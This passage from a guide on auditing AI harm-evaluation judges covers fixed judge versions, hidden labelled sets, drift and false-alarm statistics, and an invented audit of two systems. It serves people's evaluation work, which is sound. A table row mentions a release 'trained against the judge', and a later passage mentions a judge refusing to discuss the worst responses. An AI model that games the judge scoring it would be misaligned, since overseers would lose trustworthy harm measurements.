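A team should keep every scored output, its human label if it has one, the judge's raw answer, and the date. Human labels don't depend on the judge, so a team can test a new judge on old labelled outputs without more human labelling. Pozzobon and colleagues advise treating published scores as outdated if the outputs behind them are not available for rescoring.

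**Keeping the judge fixed** means using the same model version, prompt, cutoff and rule for unreadable answers. OpenAI lets users select a dated snapshot of a model, but it now lists one snapshot of its older moderation model as deprecated, so a snapshot is usable only as long as the provider runs it. Open weights can be stored indefinitely. A name such as "omni-moderation-latest" does not fix the version. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, which introduced that model, announced both more accurate scores and two new harm categories. A team that counts a text as harmful if any category is flagged could see its harm rate rise on identical texts after such an update.

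Teams should keep a hidden labelled set, which is a fixed set of texts with human labels that the current judge rescores regularly. Since the texts and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can affect its scores on them. The people who tune the judge's prompt must not see the set.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used a set of labelled texts to tell whether the judge or the system had changed. The test, which did not use harmful texts, replaced one Gemini judge with another that gave scores up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled texts, and one rescored for every five new outputs, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 texts, and one rescored for every twenty outputs, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

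Repeated checking produces false alarms. Li found that a standard significance test, rerun after each new observation, raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. A weekly test at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of years with no real change. A team that checks 10,000 System A responses a week can keep the chance of a false alarm in a year to no more than 5% by reacting only when the flagged rate moves more than about 0.7 percentage points from 4.54%.

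When the judge changes, the old and new versions should both score the stored and current outputs for a while, and people should read the outputs on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the retrained judge from the start of this section flags 268 of System A's responses, including 218 of the 454 that the old version flagged. The two versions disagree on only 286 responses. People who read those find that the new version catches 10 more harmful responses and makes 196 fewer false flags. The team still needs to check a sample of the responses that neither version flags.

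**Collect new human labels when something changes.** The table gives the triggers.

| What changes | What expires | What people should label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, prompt, cutoff or answer format | s and f | Responses on which the old and new versions disagree, plus a sample that both pass |
| Harm policy | The human labels themselves | The hidden set and the audit sample again, under the new rule |
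| A new system, or a release trained against the judge | s and f for that system | A fresh random sample of its outputs |
| Flagged rate, topics, languages or length, while scores on the hidden set hold steady | Probably s and f | A fresh sample of current outputs |
| Nothing visible for several months | Possibly s and f | A small fresh sample, including unflagged outputs |

The last row is needed because a new kind of harm that the judge misses does not change the flagged rate or the judge's results on the hidden set. Pinterest's daily human checks of a random part of its sample serve the same purpose.

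### A model report for System A and System B

In this invented audit, both systems answer the same 10,000 requests. For each system, people read every flagged response, all 500 borderline ones and 1,500 random low-scoring ones. They find 160 harmful flagged responses and 30 harmful borderline ones from System A, and 240 and 45 from System B. They also find two harmful low-scoring responses from each system. Each of these stands for about six, which adds about 12 harmful responses per system. The estimated s is therefore 160 / (160 + 30 + 12) for System A and 240 / (240 + 45 + 12) for System B.

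| Entry | What the report states | Wrong conclusion it lets a reader detect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Dated model version, full prompt, cutoff; a person reads any response for which the verdict is unreadable | Harm fell, when only the judge changed |
| Criterion | Consequence rule: the response could plausibly help cause harm | The rate is comparable with one that counts mere compliance |
| Sampling | All flagged, all borderline and 1,500 low-scoring responses per system; weighted | The judge misses little, when nobody read what it passed |
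| Raters | Two per response, a third for disagreements; blind to judge and system; alpha 0.80 | The judge is inaccurate, when the human labels are |
| s (95% interval) | A: 0.79 (0.67–0.86); B: 0.81 (0.72–0.86) | Few flags mean little harm |
| f (95% interval) | A: 3.0% (2.7–3.4%); B: 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) | A is worse because the judge flags it more |
| Flagged rate (q) | A: 4.5%; B: 3.4% | The judge's count is the harm rate |
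| Corrected rate (θ) | A: 2.0% (1.7–2.5%); B: 3.0% (2.6–3.5%) | The two systems are equally safe |
| Estimator | Human counts scaled up by group size; the intervals allow for unread responses | A narrow interval means a precise estimate, when it treats s and f as exact |
| Ranking claim | B is more harmful on these requests, by 1.0 point (0.4–1.5) | The order holds for other requests or later versions |

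The f row explains why the judge's own order is wrong, and ΔJ alone would hide the reason.

A report needs to state the judge's criterion in a full sentence, not just name the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges of attack success and notes that they define success differently and that their makers validated them under different conditions. A reader who sees only "StrongREJECT score" or "HarmBench score" can't tell whether two rates measure the same thing.

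The judge row should include the rule for unreadable verdicts because that rule can change results undetected. In one of the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the software recorded "A" as the winner whenever it could not read a judge's first answer. It kept no record of how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of a large apparent gain came from the judges. Counting a harm judge's unreadable answers as "harmless" would similarly lower q, perhaps most on the worst responses, if the judge refuses to discuss them.

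*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) is a useful model for the sampling and rater rows because it reports on its judge much as a medical paper reports on a diagnostic test. Its three physician raters saw only the case and the response. To avoid overestimating s, the researchers measured it on a separate set with many positive cases, which they assembled without looking at the judge's labels. They also disclosed that they had excluded one unreliable set of ratings, so readers can consider whether including it would have made the judge look worse.
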